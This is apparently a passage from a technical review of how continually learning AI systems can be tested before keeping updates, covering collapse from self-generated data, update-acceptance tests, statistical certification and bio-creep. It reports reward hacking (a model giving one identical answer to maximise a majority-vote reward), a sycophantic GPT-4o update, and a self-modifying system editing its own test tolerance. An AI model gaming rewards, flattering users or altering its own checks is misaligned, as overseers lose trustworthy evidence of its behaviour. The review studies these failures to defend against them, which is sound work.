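By the end of a closed-loop stream, the model's text was almost entirely repeated phrases. Such text could do harm just by filling the model's context, so the researchers saved some of it and gave it to another copy of the 125M model, which had adapted to different books. Reading the text without learning from it added 1.61 nats to the loss on real passages. Reading it and keeping the resulting weight updates added 3.87 nats. The difference of 2.27 nats is damage stored in the weights. At 3B, the stored damage was 0.19 nats, and it averaged above zero for every book in the test.

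The researchers also isolated single updates by making two identical copies of the model just before a chunk, letting both process it, and keeping the update in only one. In streams where the model had kept its earlier updates, one more update lowered the loss on the chunk by 0.035 nats but raised the loss on the next real passage by 0.038. That increase grew from 0.006 nats near the start of the stream to 0.113 near the end. When the model had discarded its earlier updates, a single update lowered the loss on its chunk much more, by 0.137 nats, and raised the loss on real text by only 0.0045. A better fit to the source therefore doesn't indicate whether an update helps elsewhere.

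Gradient alignment accounts for much of this harm. Luo and colleagues computed the cosine of the angle between the gradients on the generated chunk and on the next real passage. The more the two gradients opposed each other, the more harm the update did. Rank correlations between the cosine and the harm ranged from −0.50 to −0.79 at the two smaller model sizes. On average, the gradients were nearly perpendicular when the model had discarded its earlier updates and slightly opposed when it had kept them. The cosine can't be used as it stands to prevent the harm, because calculating it requires the real passage on which the harm is then measured.

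The damage was also uneven, which the average doesn't show. When the researchers replayed late passages to other copies of the model, learning from one did an average of 0.75 nats of damage, but the median was only 0.006. Every passage that did more than 0.5 nats of damage came from 4 of the 24 recorded streams. An operator who checked a few streams could easily have picked only healthy ones.

### Letting independent text decide

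Two simple precautions reduced the harm, but both had limits. The default generator never chose the least likely tokens. Letting it choose any token, as the two-word model does, cut the harm at 125M from 3.01 to 1.45 nats, but the loss was still rising when the stream ended. Restoring the starting weights every eight chunks cut the harm to 0.17 nats, but in a test on real text the same resets preserved only 44% of the benefit of learning.

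Mixing in real text worked better, provided it arrived often enough. In streams from a separate set of longer books, replacing 21 of the 105 generated chunks with evenly spaced real ones left about 7% of the harm. With 33 real chunks, 6% of the harm remained when they were evenly spaced, but about 60% remained when they came in bursts, which left runs of up to 12 generated chunks.

Their main remedy, which they call Settlement, tests an update before making it permanent. For weights W, a proposed change δ and a passage q of real text, it calculates

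A = (loss on q with W) − (loss on q with W + δ)

and keeps the change only if A is zero or more. With Settlement, the final loss was 0.07 nats above that of a model that discarded its updates at 125M, and 0.02 below it at 760M. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero. But Settlement accepted only 22 of 936 updates from generated text at 125M and 18 of 312 at 760M. It avoided the harm mainly by refusing to learn from the model's own text, so these results don't show that such text taught the model anything.

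On a stream of real text, however, Settlement accepted 89 of 113 updates, and the model improved slightly more than one that kept them all. Settlement judges each update on top of those already accepted, because updates that pass separately can do harm together. When 113 real-text updates were tested separately against the same weights, all of them passed, but applying them together made predictions about 1.1 nats worse than no learning. The one-weight model can fail in the same way. Its weight is 1, and 1.5 would be right at x = 2. An increase of 0.4 lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.02, so three proposals of 0.4 would each pass alone, but together they take the weight to 2.2 and the loss to 0.98.

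Settlement needs some text that is known to be real. If the system has reliable labels for the source of every chunk, rejecting generated text is easier and gave a slightly lower loss. Settlement did better than rejection when about 39% or more of the labels were wrong.

Labels don't help when all the training data come from an agent's own actions. Luo and colleagues tested such an agent, built on Qwen3-4B, in WebShop, a simulated online store. Learning from its own actions raised the agent's average reward from 0.331 to 0.436 but lowered the share of goals it met in full from 16.0% to 10.5%, a decline that someone tracking only average reward would have missed. When Settlement used the store's reward to select updates, the agent met 18.5% of its goals in full, although the tasks used for selection came from the same pool as the final test tasks and may have overlapped with them.

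In a second environment, of household tasks described in text, an agent with 27 billion parameters completed 87% of 134 unfamiliar tasks without updates. When it kept every update, it completed none of them in two of three runs, and halving the size of the updates didn't prevent this. With Settlement, it completed between 88% and 94%. Over all 274 tasks, Settlement's average gain over no updates was less than two percentage points, so the evidence that it prevents severe failures is clearer than the evidence that it improves the agent.

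### Learning from confidence and majority votes

Some update rules depend even more on the model's own output, because they use its predictions to score its answers. A common rule minimises entropy, which for class probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. With two classes, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 have an entropy of 0.67 nats, and certainty has an entropy of zero. Lowering entropy makes the model more confident, which helps if its best guesses are mostly right. But a model that gives the same answer to every input with certainty also has zero entropy.

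Suppose a model sorts pictures into cats and dogs. It adds a bias b to a signal that is +1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, and calls the picture a cat if the total z is positive. It gives "cat" a probability of p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). With b = 0 it is always right. The gradient of the entropy for one picture with respect to b is −z × p(1 − p), so an update that reduces entropy raises b for a cat and lowers it for a dog. With six cats and four dogs, the net effect is to raise b. Once b passes 1, the model calls every dog a cat, and the dogs raise b too. Entropy keeps falling towards zero while accuracy drops from 100% to 60%.

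*Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) records this collapse in an image classifier. Under severe noise, the model increasingly put every picture in the same class. The size of its gradient rose sharply and then fell to almost zero, so a small gradient did not show that learning had gone well. The same update rule worked under milder noise. One of the paper's safeguards restores the original weights when the average entropy, which training is meant to lower, becomes so low that it suggests the model has collapsed.

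The problem persists in more recent tests reported in *ZeroSiam* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025). They ran Tent, a standard entropy minimisation method, on five image models, using pictures with 15 kinds of damage. When the stream contained one kind of damage at a time in shuffled order, Tent raised average accuracy from 29.0% to 33.5%. When all 15 kinds were mixed in one stream, Tent's accuracy was 14.3%, compared with 29.9% for the frozen models. Their own method adds a small layer that gives the model a second output. It lowers the entropy of this second output but penalises differences from the original output. On the mixed stream, this method reached 44.2% accuracy.

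They also used Tent to minimise entropy in a language model with 8 billion parameters while it solved mathematics problems. On a competition test with only 30 problems, Tent raised the score from one correct answer to two (3.3% to 6.7%). On a broader set of college mathematics problems, it lowered accuracy from 25.0% to 24.2%.

A majority vote over several answers gives a somewhat more informative signal. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model answer each problem 32 times. They trained the model by reinforcement learning without correct solutions, rewarding every answer that matched the most common one. Accuracy on separate competition problems rose at first, roughly doubling at its peak. With two of the three training sets, it matched the accuracy achieved by training with the correct solutions.

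On the third and hardest set, which had about 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training with correct solutions kept improving the model. The reward jumped as accuracy fell. By then the model was writing what looked like random text, followed by the same final answer to every question. This maximizes the reward because identical answers always agree with the majority.

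Shafayat and colleagues also trained the model directly on the test problems, again without solutions. For nearly every problem it settled on a single answer, yet accuracy stayed high, though the gain over the original model's majority vote was modest. They conjecture that accuracy held up because there were few problems. If a share s of the answers agree with the majority, their rewards are 1 − s above average and the other answers' rewards are s below it. Once all 32 answers agree, every reward equals the average and training stops. With 30 problems, the model can reach this point while its answers are still sensible. With a large set, new disagreements keep arising, and the model can eliminate them all by giving the same answer to every problem.

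Training stayed stable and reached comparable accuracy when the majority answers came from the frozen original model and were never revised. This closely parallels the frozen writer in Luo and colleagues' experiment. Relabelling by the improved model added little, which suggests that much of the benefit came from knowledge the model already had. Stopping early also worked, and a labelled sample of 1% of the training set, about 174 problems, was enough to find a stopping point close to the peak.

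A frozen reference can still fail if it is replaced at a bad moment. In *When Should the Teacher Move?*, Guo, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a teacher, which was an earlier copy of the model with access to feedback on its answers. In runs of 100 steps, copying the model into the teacher every 50 steps gave the best score of the schedules they tried. In a run of 300 steps, training on the same schedule collapsed at step 189 and finished with a test score of zero. They attribute the collapse to a copy made while the model was temporarily drifting, after which the teacher reinforced the fault. Replacing the teacher only when reward had risen and answer lengths were stable gave a final score of 0.806, with three replacements instead of six.

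### Gains from a signal with no information

The signals discussed so far were informative at first and then lost their value. Experiments with random rewards show that a model can also improve when the signal never contained any information about the right answer. According to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), Shao and co-authors first showed in 2025 that models such as Qwen2.5-Math became substantially more accurate when trained on random or incorrect rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes three such rewards: a coin flip, a reward for wrong answers only, and a reward for agreeing with a majority answer that is wrong.

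One explanation is contamination, meaning that test problems had appeared in the model's earlier training data. Training with any reward might then make the model recall solutions it had already stored. *Reasoning or Memorization?* raises this challenge, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* traces the effect to particular layers of the network, which it describes as switching the model from reasoning to memorised answers. For those tests, it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That is a strong assumption, because a model could start getting a question right for other reasons, such as writing its answer in the expected format.

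*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) studies random rewards on datasets not listed among Qwen2.5-Math's training sources, and attributes their effect mainly to a change in entropy. It points to clipping, a common safeguard that ignores further pushes on a token once its probability has moved too far in the direction of the push. With a limit of 20%, clipping never blocks an upward push on a token with probability 0.9, because that probability can't rise by 20%. But it can fall below 0.72, and clipping then blocks downward pushes while still allowing upward ones. Random pushes can therefore make likely tokens even more likely. If the model's usual approach to a problem is good, following it more consistently could raise accuracy without any information from the reward.

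These explanations are compatible, and the size of each effect probably depends on the model and the data. Either way, comparing the updated model with a frozen one is not enough to show that it learned from the signal. To find out whether users' ratings improved a model, a developer also needs to compare it with a copy trained the same way but with the ratings shuffled among the answers. If both versions improve equally, the gain is real but the ratings did not cause it.

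### When users supply the signal

Users' reactions come from outside the model, so they can contain new information, but the model still influences which reactions it receives. Cursor trains its code-completion model, which handles over 400 million requests a day, on whether programmers accept its suggestions. Jackson and colleagues report that the September 2025 version made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher accept rate.

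An accept rate can rise even if the model's suggestions don't improve. Suppose a model has 100 opportunities to make a suggestion. In 40 cases the programmer would accept with probability 60%, and in the other 60 with probability 15%. If the model makes every suggestion, programmers accept 24 + 9 = 33 of them, a rate of 33%. If it makes only the first 40, the rate rises to 60%, but programmers accept only 24 suggestions, nine fewer than before.

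If Cursor's 28% is relative to the old acceptance rate, the number of accepted suggestions per request barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01 times the old number), and the gain was mostly in fewer rejected suggestions. For example, if the old rate was 25%, then 1,000 old suggestions included 750 rejections, and the 790 that replaced them included about 537. This could still be an improvement, because unwanted suggestions interrupt people. Suppose an accepted suggestion is worth 1 and a rejected one is worth −c. In the invented example, showing everything is worth 33 − 67c and showing only the stronger suggestions is worth 24 − 16c, so showing only the stronger ones is better if c is above about 0.18.

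More generally, a suggestion with acceptance probability p is worth showing if p exceeds c/(1 + c). If c is one third, the threshold is 25%. ZenML's *Online Reinforcement Learning for Code Completion at Scale* describes Cursor's training as aiming for a rule like this, with the model showing a suggestion only if its chance of acceptance exceeds a target. But a model receives no reactions to the suggestions it holds back, so if it wrongly learns that programmers dislike a certain kind of suggestion and stops offering it, later data will not correct the mistake unless the model sometimes tries again.

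Acceptance is also only a proxy for usefulness. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company originally optimised its coding assistant, Copilot, for the highest possible acceptance rate. It then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions, and began to optimise other measures as well, including how many accepted characters stay in the code. Rejections are noisy too. In RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, an open-source imitation of Cursor's method, the software records a rejection if the programmer doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, so someone who stops to read a long suggestion may be counted as having refused it.

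In conversation, a more worrying problem is that people may give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them rather than because it is good. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said the training included, alongside other changes, a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was an ordinary release, and the model was not learning continuously. A system that updated itself on such ratings every few hours could be rewarded for the same behavior, with less time for anyone to notice.

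### Whether a gain survives release

A proxy can also be accurate before an update and misleading after it, because releasing the update changes the conditions under which people measured it. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Gets Worse*, give the name improvement fidelity to the extent to which gains on a proxy remain gains after release. Let π be the version in use and π′ the proposed replacement. Let V be the score from a cheap test, and let J(π, M) be the true performance of π in a world M. Write M[π] for the world as it becomes when π is in use. Then

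apparent gain = V(π′) − V(π)

actual gain = J(π′, M[π′]) − J(π, M[π]).

Suppose a poker program wins 10 chips an hour against its regular opponents. A new version that bluffs more wins 12 against their current play, so a test shows a gain of 2. Once the opponents adjust to the bluffing, the new version wins only 8, 2 fewer than the old version. The test result was accurate, but only for opponents who hadn't yet adjusted. The program can cause this adjustment without intending to influence its opponents.

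Wang and colleagues prove that if the test scores every version to within ε of that version's true performance in the world it creates, the apparent gain from an update is within 2ε of the actual gain. With ε = 1, an apparent gain of more than 2 would be a real gain. A small average error does not guarantee this. For example, a test might score 100 versions whose true scores are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and get all of them right except two neighbours, whose scores it swaps. Its average error is only about 0.0002. But if the update process always proposes replacing the better neighbour with the worse one, the test will show a gain every time, even though each update makes the model worse. A developer should therefore check a test on the kind of changes that the update process actually proposes.

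Measuring the actual gain of every candidate would often be impractical. Wang and colleagues' method, PIVOT-KG, starts from the easily computed scores and a statistical model of how wrong such scores have been in earlier cases. It then runs a limited number of realistic trials where they are most likely to change the decision. Suppose candidate X has an estimated gain of 5, give or take 1, candidate Y has 4, give or take 3, and candidate Z has −2, give or take 1. A trial of Y could easily reverse the choice, whereas a trial of Z is almost useless because Z will hardly ever turn out best. Each trial compares the candidate with the current version under the same starting conditions and random events, and keeping the current version is always an option.

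The evidence for this comes only from simulations. In 51 of 90 decisions across two simplified poker games and a multi-agent environment called Melting Pot, the quick test and the simulated release had no best option in common. In a further study of Leduc, one of the poker games, 2.5% of the candidates with an apparent gain proved harmful when opponents adapted for one step, and 51.7% did when opponents adapted for eight. If a trial ends before people have adjusted, many of the updates that pass it can therefore do harm later.

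The evidence for PIVOT-KG itself is mixed. The table compares its regret with that of spreading the same number of trials evenly or at random. Regret here is the actual gain of the best available option minus that of the chosen one. The intervals are 95% confidence intervals for the reduction in regret, and each environment has its own scale.

| Simulation | Trials allowed | Regret with evenly spread trials | Regret with PIVOT-KG | Interval for the reduction |
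|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 2 | 0.046 | 0.009 | 0.014 to 0.064 |
| Kuhn poker | 2 | 0.058 | 0.056 | 0.000 to 0.006 |
| Melting Pot | 2 | 1.742 | 0.836 | −0.784 to 3.401 |
| HighwayEnv driving, redesigned test | 4 | 0.0435 | 0.0055 | 0.0300 to 0.0474 |

The benefit is clear in Leduc, negligible in Kuhn and uncertain in Melting Pot. The strong driving result came from a redesigned test with more candidates, after two earlier versions were inconclusive at their main trial budgets. In one of those versions, PIVOT-KG did worse than evenly spread trials when limited to one trial. Results from a second driving simulator, MetaDrive, were also inconclusive. Choosing trials carefully seems to help when a trial is precise enough to settle the decision, but it can't make up for trials that are too noisy or too few.

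The definition of actual gain is useful even without the method, because it shows a weakness in companies' live trials. In a trial on 5% of traffic, like Kuaishou's advertising trials, most users still see the old system, so advertisers have little reason to change their bids or advertisements. The trial measures the new version largely under conditions shaped by the old one, and advertisers may not start to respond until the company releases the new version to everyone.

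## Testing updates before they are kept

In a live trial, some users receive an update while the company is still testing it. A stricter policy is to keep every change out of use until there is enough evidence for it, and the strictest evidence would be a mathematical proof.

### A machine that changes only on proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. One part of the program interacts with its environment, and another searches for proofs. The program starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, what is known about its environment, and a utility function, typically the expected total of future rewards. The proof searcher goes through possible rewrites, each paired with a proof about it. When it proves that making a rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the code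 unchanged, the program makes the rewrite, which can replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

Leaving the code as it is includes continuing to search, so the proof also shows that the rewrite is better than waiting for another one, as long as the searcher's axioms are consistent and true of its world. In this sense, every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal. The machine can even replace its utility function, but only if the new one leads to better results as measured by the old one.

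Some of these proofs are easy. Schmidhuber gives the example of doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher, which is clearly worth the moment it takes to install. It is harder to prove that the step from 1 to 1.2 in the one-weight model is an improvement. Whether the step lowers the average loss depends on the mix of cases, so the proof needs an axiom about which cases will arrive, or at least how probable they are. For a large language model, the axioms would have to describe how its users behave, and the proof would have to show how a change to billions of weights affects its answers to them.

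According to *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), proving that a change is beneficial is impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions. Even a seemingly obvious improvement, such as a new testing tool for a coding agent, can suit one setup and confuse an agent in another. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013) notes that the proof must also show that all later rewrites will remain beneficial, which it calls "extremely hard indeed". Schmidhuber presents this requirement as a strength, because a single proof then covers every later change that the rewrite affects. He also accepts the drawback that his machine must ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove with the time and memory it has.

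### Replacing the proof with a test

Zhang and colleagues kept the self-rewriting program but replaced the proof with benchmark scores. Their Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent built around a frozen language model. In each of 80 rounds, an agent from an archive rewrites its own code and the software tests the result on programming tasks. The best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The archive keeps every version that runs and can still edit code, whether or not it scores well, because a later improvement might build on a poor version.

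A score that helped select a version tends to overstate how good that version is. Suppose 80 versions would all solve 20% of tasks in the long run, and each attempts 60 tasks. The luckiest version will typically solve about 20 of the 60, or 33%. The Darwin Gödel Machine gained far more than this kind of luck would explain, but a typical online update has a small effect, so luck could account for all of an apparent gain.

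*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, October 2025, later substantially revised) therefore requires fresh evidence for each change. An attempt to replace the version in use (the incumbent) with a proposed new version (the candidate) goes as follows.

1. The system produces a candidate, using whatever data it likes.
2. The tester freezes both versions, chooses the score, and sets α, the permitted risk of accepting a candidate that is no better.
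3. Both versions answer the same cases, which the tester draws only after the freeze.
4. If the test passes, the candidate replaces the incumbent. Otherwise the incumbent stays.
5. The tester counts α as spent, even if the candidate failed or the test broke off.

A false commitment is the acceptance of a candidate whose true gain is zero or negative. Let α₁, α₂ and so on be the risks for successive attempts, and let δ be a limit on their sum. Then

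P(any false commitment) ≤ P(one at attempt 1) + P(one at attempt 2) + … ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … ≤ δ.

The first inequality holds whether or not the attempts are independent, so a candidate may depend on everything that happened earlier. The second requires each test to stay within its own risk limit given that history, so the cases must be fresh. One suitable schedule is α_k = δ/(k(k+1)). This equals δ × (1/k − 1/(k+1)), so neighbouring terms cancel in the sum and the total never exceeds δ. Without a shared budget, if 40 useless candidates each face an independent test with a 5% risk of passing it, the chance that at least one passes is about 87%.

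If the score and the mix of cases stay the same, and only accepted candidates change the system, then every accepted update is an improvement with probability at least 1 − δ. This guarantee is much weaker than what a Gödel machine proves, because it covers only the tested score and not the system's whole future. It also doesn't ensure that any update will pass, since a tester who rejected every update would satisfy it too.

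Wu and colleagues measured the trade-off on a task where they could calculate the true effect of every change. A program approximates 36 integrals, and each proposal changes how finely it divides the range. The score is the share of integrals the program approximates to within 0.001. They ran 2,000 sequences of 40 proposals under each policy.

| Policy for keeping a change | Sequences with a false commitment | Average final score | Average number of paired answers |
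|---|---|---|---|
| Short screening on 8 tasks | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Screening, then a test with 5% risk each time | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Screening, then a test under a shared 5% budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

Testing raised the final score by less than two points and used about nine times as many answers as screening. With a stricter tolerance of 0.0001, screening alone made no false commitments and all three active policies finished at 61.0%, so testing had no benefit. The shared budget did no better than separate tests in either case.

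In a second simulation with artificial effects, the shared budget cut the proportion of sequences with a false commitment from 3–4% to at most 0.2%. But nearly all the errors it prevented were changes with no effect, which do no direct harm. It also blocked real improvements: where the available gains were small, the average final score was about 0.03, compared with 0.12 under separate tests.

Wu and colleagues also ran the procedure on an image classifier. The first candidate was right where the incumbent was wrong on 3,941 of 25,000 draws, and wrong where the incumbent was right on 954. It passed with a gain of 11.9 points. The next candidate, trained from the new incumbent, had looked 0.4 points better during development. In the test, however, it was right where the incumbent was wrong on 401 draws and wrong where the incumbent was right on 405, so the incumbent stayed. On a separate set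 of images the rejected candidate was 0.04 points better, so rejecting it lost little accuracy. Each test took about half a minute of computing, compared with four hours for the training. Testing took little effort because labelled images were already available.

### What it costs to certify a one-point gain

The number of cases a test needs depends mostly on how small a gain it has to detect. For scores between 0 and 1, the simplest test that Wu and colleagues describe accepts a candidate if its average advantage over n pairs is more than √(2 ln(1/α)/n). Let μ be the true gain. By a standard inequality, the average falls short of μ by more than √(2 ln(1/β)/n) with probability at most β. The candidate therefore passes with probability at least 1 − β if μ is larger than the two square roots together, which means

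n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))².

With a total budget of 0.05 on the schedule above, a true gain of one percentage point (μ = 0.01) and an 80% chance of acceptance (β = 0.2), the formula gives about 203,000 pairs at the first attempt, where α is 0.025. At the tenth attempt, α is about 0.00045 and the formula gives about 327,000 pairs.

These numbers are sufficient, but fewer pairs can be enough, because the formula allows for the greatest possible variation in the differences between the two versions. Two versions of one model usually agree on most cases, so their differences vary less. If only the candidate is right on 3% of cases and only the incumbent is right on 2%, a test that uses only the disagreements needs roughly 4,000 pairs at the first attempt and 9,000 at the tenth.

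Testing a single gradient step is still impractical. If the step improves accuracy by a hundredth of a point, the formula requires 10,000 times as many pairs, about 2 billion. Even if the two versions disagree on only one case in 2,000, the more efficient test needs about 400,000 labelled cases to approve a step that the system may have computed from one click. A developer with that many labelled cases could train on them instead. Settlement, which checks each update on a passage of real text, is practical because it doesn't limit its errors in this way.

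A fixed lifetime error budget also makes approval harder over time. In one noisy simulated task with at most 512 observations per test, a real gain had a 24% chance of passing at the first attempt and a 5% chance at the tenth. No valid test could have raised the chance at the tenth attempt above 15%. Wu and colleagues prove that if the size of each test is capped in such a setting, the number of accepted updates is certain to be finite. A system meant to learn indefinitely must therefore gather more evidence for later updates or give up the lifetime guarantee. Renewing the budget every year would limit the errors in each year, but the total risk would keep growing.

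### Certifying a checkpoint or an update rule

Single steps are too small to test, so a developer can either let many steps accumulate and test the resulting checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), or test the update rule and then let it run. Wu and colleagues warn that these tests support different claims, and that evidence for one claim doesn't establish the other.

For example, suppose the one-weight model's weight is 1 and some users report that the right answer at x = 2 is 1, when it is actually 3. With the usual step size of 0.1, an update on a correct report lowers the loss at x = 2, measured against the right answer, from 0.5 to 0.18, while an update on a false report raises it to 0.98.

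If 90% of reports are correct, the average loss after one update is 0.9 × 0.18 + 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.26. The rule then improves the model on average, but one in ten of the checkpoints it produces is worse than the frozen model. If only 10% of reports are correct, the average loss is 0.90, and the rule makes the model worse on average. Even then, a checkpoint updated on a correct report is better than the frozen model and would pass a fair test.

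A certificate for an update rule also depends on the starting weight. Suppose the weight has reached 1.5, which is correct at x = 2. A correct report changes nothing, while a false one moves the weight to 1.1 and raises the loss from 0 to 0.32. With 90% correct reports, the average loss rises from 0 to 0.032. The rule that helped at a weight of 1 does harm at 1.5, and its own updates move the weight from 1 towards 1.5. A useful certificate would have to cover all the weights the system might reach. The earlier proof that the weight stays between 1 and 1.5 covered them, but it assumed that reported answers always lie between 2 and 3, so a single report of 1 could move the weight outside that range.

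Testing a rule also takes much more computation than testing a checkpoint, because each observation requires a fresh run of both the old and new procedures, rather than a comparison of two answers to one case. The revised paper no longer counts several changes that its original figures labelled as accepted, because the evidence shown did not support them. For one change, 25 paired training runs on a standard image task gave an average gain of 2.35 points, but the lower confidence limit was a loss of nearly 80 points.

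Testing checkpoints seems more realistic for a system that releases a new version every few hours, as Cursor does. A system that updates on every click leaves no time for such a test, so its operator has to rely on a certified update rule, with limits on the data and step sizes. Those limits may fail, so the operator also needs to check the system's checkpoints regularly.

### Small losses that add up

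Showing that an update is better takes many test cases, so testers sometimes require only that it is not much worse. In medicine this is called a non-inferiority test, and the permitted loss is called the margin. If the margin is one point and each update is compared with the last, ten updates can lose ten points in total even though each one passed. Drug researchers call this gradual decline bio-creep. It can occur when each new treatment only has to be not much worse than the one approved before it.

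Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated bio-creep in diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019). They scored each model on sensitivity, the share of sick patients it detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update was acceptable if it was at most 5 points worse on either measure and better on at least one.

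In one simulation, each update the manufacturer proposed lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25 points, and the measure that fell alternated from one update to the next. Every update was acceptable compared with the version before it, but two in a row lowered both measures by 1.25 points. In another simulation, the proposed updates improved for a while and then alternately declined and recovered. In a third, the manufacturer kept retraining the same kind of model on a growing set of patients. The table gives specificity, averaged over 50 runs.

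| What each candidate must be acceptable against | Declining proposals, at the end | Rising and falling proposals, at the end | Retraining on more data, average over the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: approve every update | No better than guessing | 71.2% | 92.8% |
| The first model | 77.8% | 74.9% | 88.4% |
| The latest approved model | 71.9% | 80.1% | 87.9% |
| Every approved model, with a limit on errors | 78.1% | 79.9% | 85.8% |
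| No updates allowed | 78.7% | 69.7% | 68.8% |

Comparing candidates with only the latest model allowed bio-creep, and specificity fell by about 7 points. Comparing them with only the first model prevented most of that loss, but later gains could be lost because a version could be much worse than its predecessor and still match the original. Comparing them with every approved model protected against both problems but was slower to approve good updates, which is why it does worse in the last column. When nearly every update is good, approving everything works best, so the value of testing depends on how often proposed updates are harmful.

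Wu and colleagues avoid bio-creep by requiring each update to make a real gain on a single fixed score. If each version is better than the one before on that score, the latest is also better than the first. But abilities that the score doesn't measure could still decline little by little as the score rises.

The protection also weakens when conditions change. Feng and colleagues found that their policies performed poorly when the ranking of two models kept reversing, because a bad update could look good when it was tested. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), explains that the earlier guarantees require data drawn independently from one unchanging distribution. Many systems learn online because their data do not meet this requirement. Feng and colleagues also concluded that none of their automatic policies could control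 errors indefinitely without becoming very slow to approve good updates. They suggest that experts might review the software thoroughly every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

### Betting when there are no right answers

All these tests need correct answers, which are often unavailable once a model is in use. Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024) developed a safeguard for this situation in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*. Their method tries to keep the model's confidence distributed as it was before deployment, rather than minimising its entropy, because minimising entropy can make the model confidently wrong.

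Before release, the developer runs the frozen model on ordinary unlabelled pictures and records the entropy of each prediction. In use, the program converts each new entropy into a rank u, the share of recorded entropies that are lower. If nothing has changed, the ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1. The program bets pretend money that they don't. It starts with 1 unit and after each picture multiplies its money by

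1 + ε × (u − 0.5),

where ε, between −2 and 2, sets the direction and size of the bet. The program must choose ε before it sees u. If the ranks really are even, the expected multiplier is 1 for any ε, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most one in 20. Now suppose blurred pictures make the model less certain, so that every rank is 0.8, and ε is 1. The money grows by 30% with each picture and passes 20 units after 12 pictures.

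The bet also determines the update. The program replaces each rank u with an adjusted rank,

½ × ε × u² + (1 − ε/2) × u,

looks up the entropy at that rank, and takes a gradient step that moves the model's entropy towards it. For u = 0.8 and ε = 1, the adjusted rank is 0.72, so the step makes the model slightly more confident. When the ranks look even, ε stays near 0, the adjusted rank is almost the same as u, and the weights hardly move. This gives the method some protection against needless updates.

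Across 15 kinds of severe image damage, each tested separately, the method raised one image model's average accuracy from 51.7% to 67.4%, compared with 64.1% for the best competing method. It raised a second model's accuracy from 31.4% to 38.9%, while Tent, which minimises entropy, lowered it to 25.5%. On undamaged images, accuracy stayed about the same, and the method changed the weights much less than the competing methods did.

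Without labels, the bet can only check whether the average rank has moved. It would detect a collapse into certainty, because entropies near zero have ranks near zero. It would miss a model that confused cats with dogs while staying as confident as before. It would also miss a change that made half the ranks 0.1 and half 0.9, since their average is still 0.5. Bar and colleagues also acknowledge that a new mix of classes can trigger an unnecessary update. If dogs are harder to recognise than cats and more of the inputs are dogs, the ranks rise even though the model works as well as before. The bet can therefore provide evidence that something has changed, but it cannot show that the update was an improvement.

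When the right answers are known, the same arithmetic can test for improvement, and Wu and colleagues used it this way in their experiment on integrals. The tester bets that the candidate will do better, multiplying the money by 1 + λ when only the candidate is right and by 1 − λ when only the incumbent is. The candidate passes when the money reaches 1/α, which is 40 units for a risk of 0.025. With λ = 0.5, ten wins in a row are enough. The tester can check the balance after every case and stop once the candidate passes, whereas repeated checks would invalidate a test designed for a fixed number of cases.

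### Keeping the evaluator out of reach

A test can't show that an update is an improvement if the update can change the test. Suppose a program keeps any version of the one-weight model whose answers are within 0.1 of the right ones, and an update can edit that tolerance as well as the weight. If an update raised the tolerance to 2, almost any version would pass, and the record would contain only passes.

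Wu and colleagues therefore place the evaluator, access to the test cases, the test code and the record of how much risk has been used in a protected layer that no candidate can alter. Changing this layer requires a separate justification, because test results can show that a candidate answers better but not which future candidates a new test would accept. The Darwin Gödel Machine has a similar boundary, since its agents can rewrite their own code but not the process that maintains the archive and selects parents. Schmidhuber's machine needs no such boundary in theory, because its proof must cover everything a rewritten searcher would later do.

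A test that is protected from edits can still be a poor test. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Cheng and co-authors on revisions to a coding agent, in which the project's own tests rejected only 25.3% of the revisions that changed the agent's behaviour. Test suites that the researchers found by searching rejected 59.9%, and wrongly rejected 4.0% of harmless revisions. Reusing a test also leaks information about it, so later candidates can come to fit the test rather than the task. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this could happen in their image experiment. Its certificate covers accuracy on one fixed pool of images, and repeated feedback could improve accuracy on that pool without improving it on new images.

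The evidence must also match the claim. Pu and colleagues distinguish claims about one update, about its successors, and about the mechanism that produces updates.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Example in the one-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| This update helps | A comparison before and after, on the intended task | A weight of 1.2 does better than 1 on a stated mix of cases |
| Its successors keep the gain | Later versions inherit and use the change, and still show the gain when retested | The advantage remains after a hundred more updates |
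| The revised mechanism is better | From the same starting point and with equal resources, it produces better later updates than the old mechanism | Trying five step sizes works better than halving, with as many trial steps allowed for halving |

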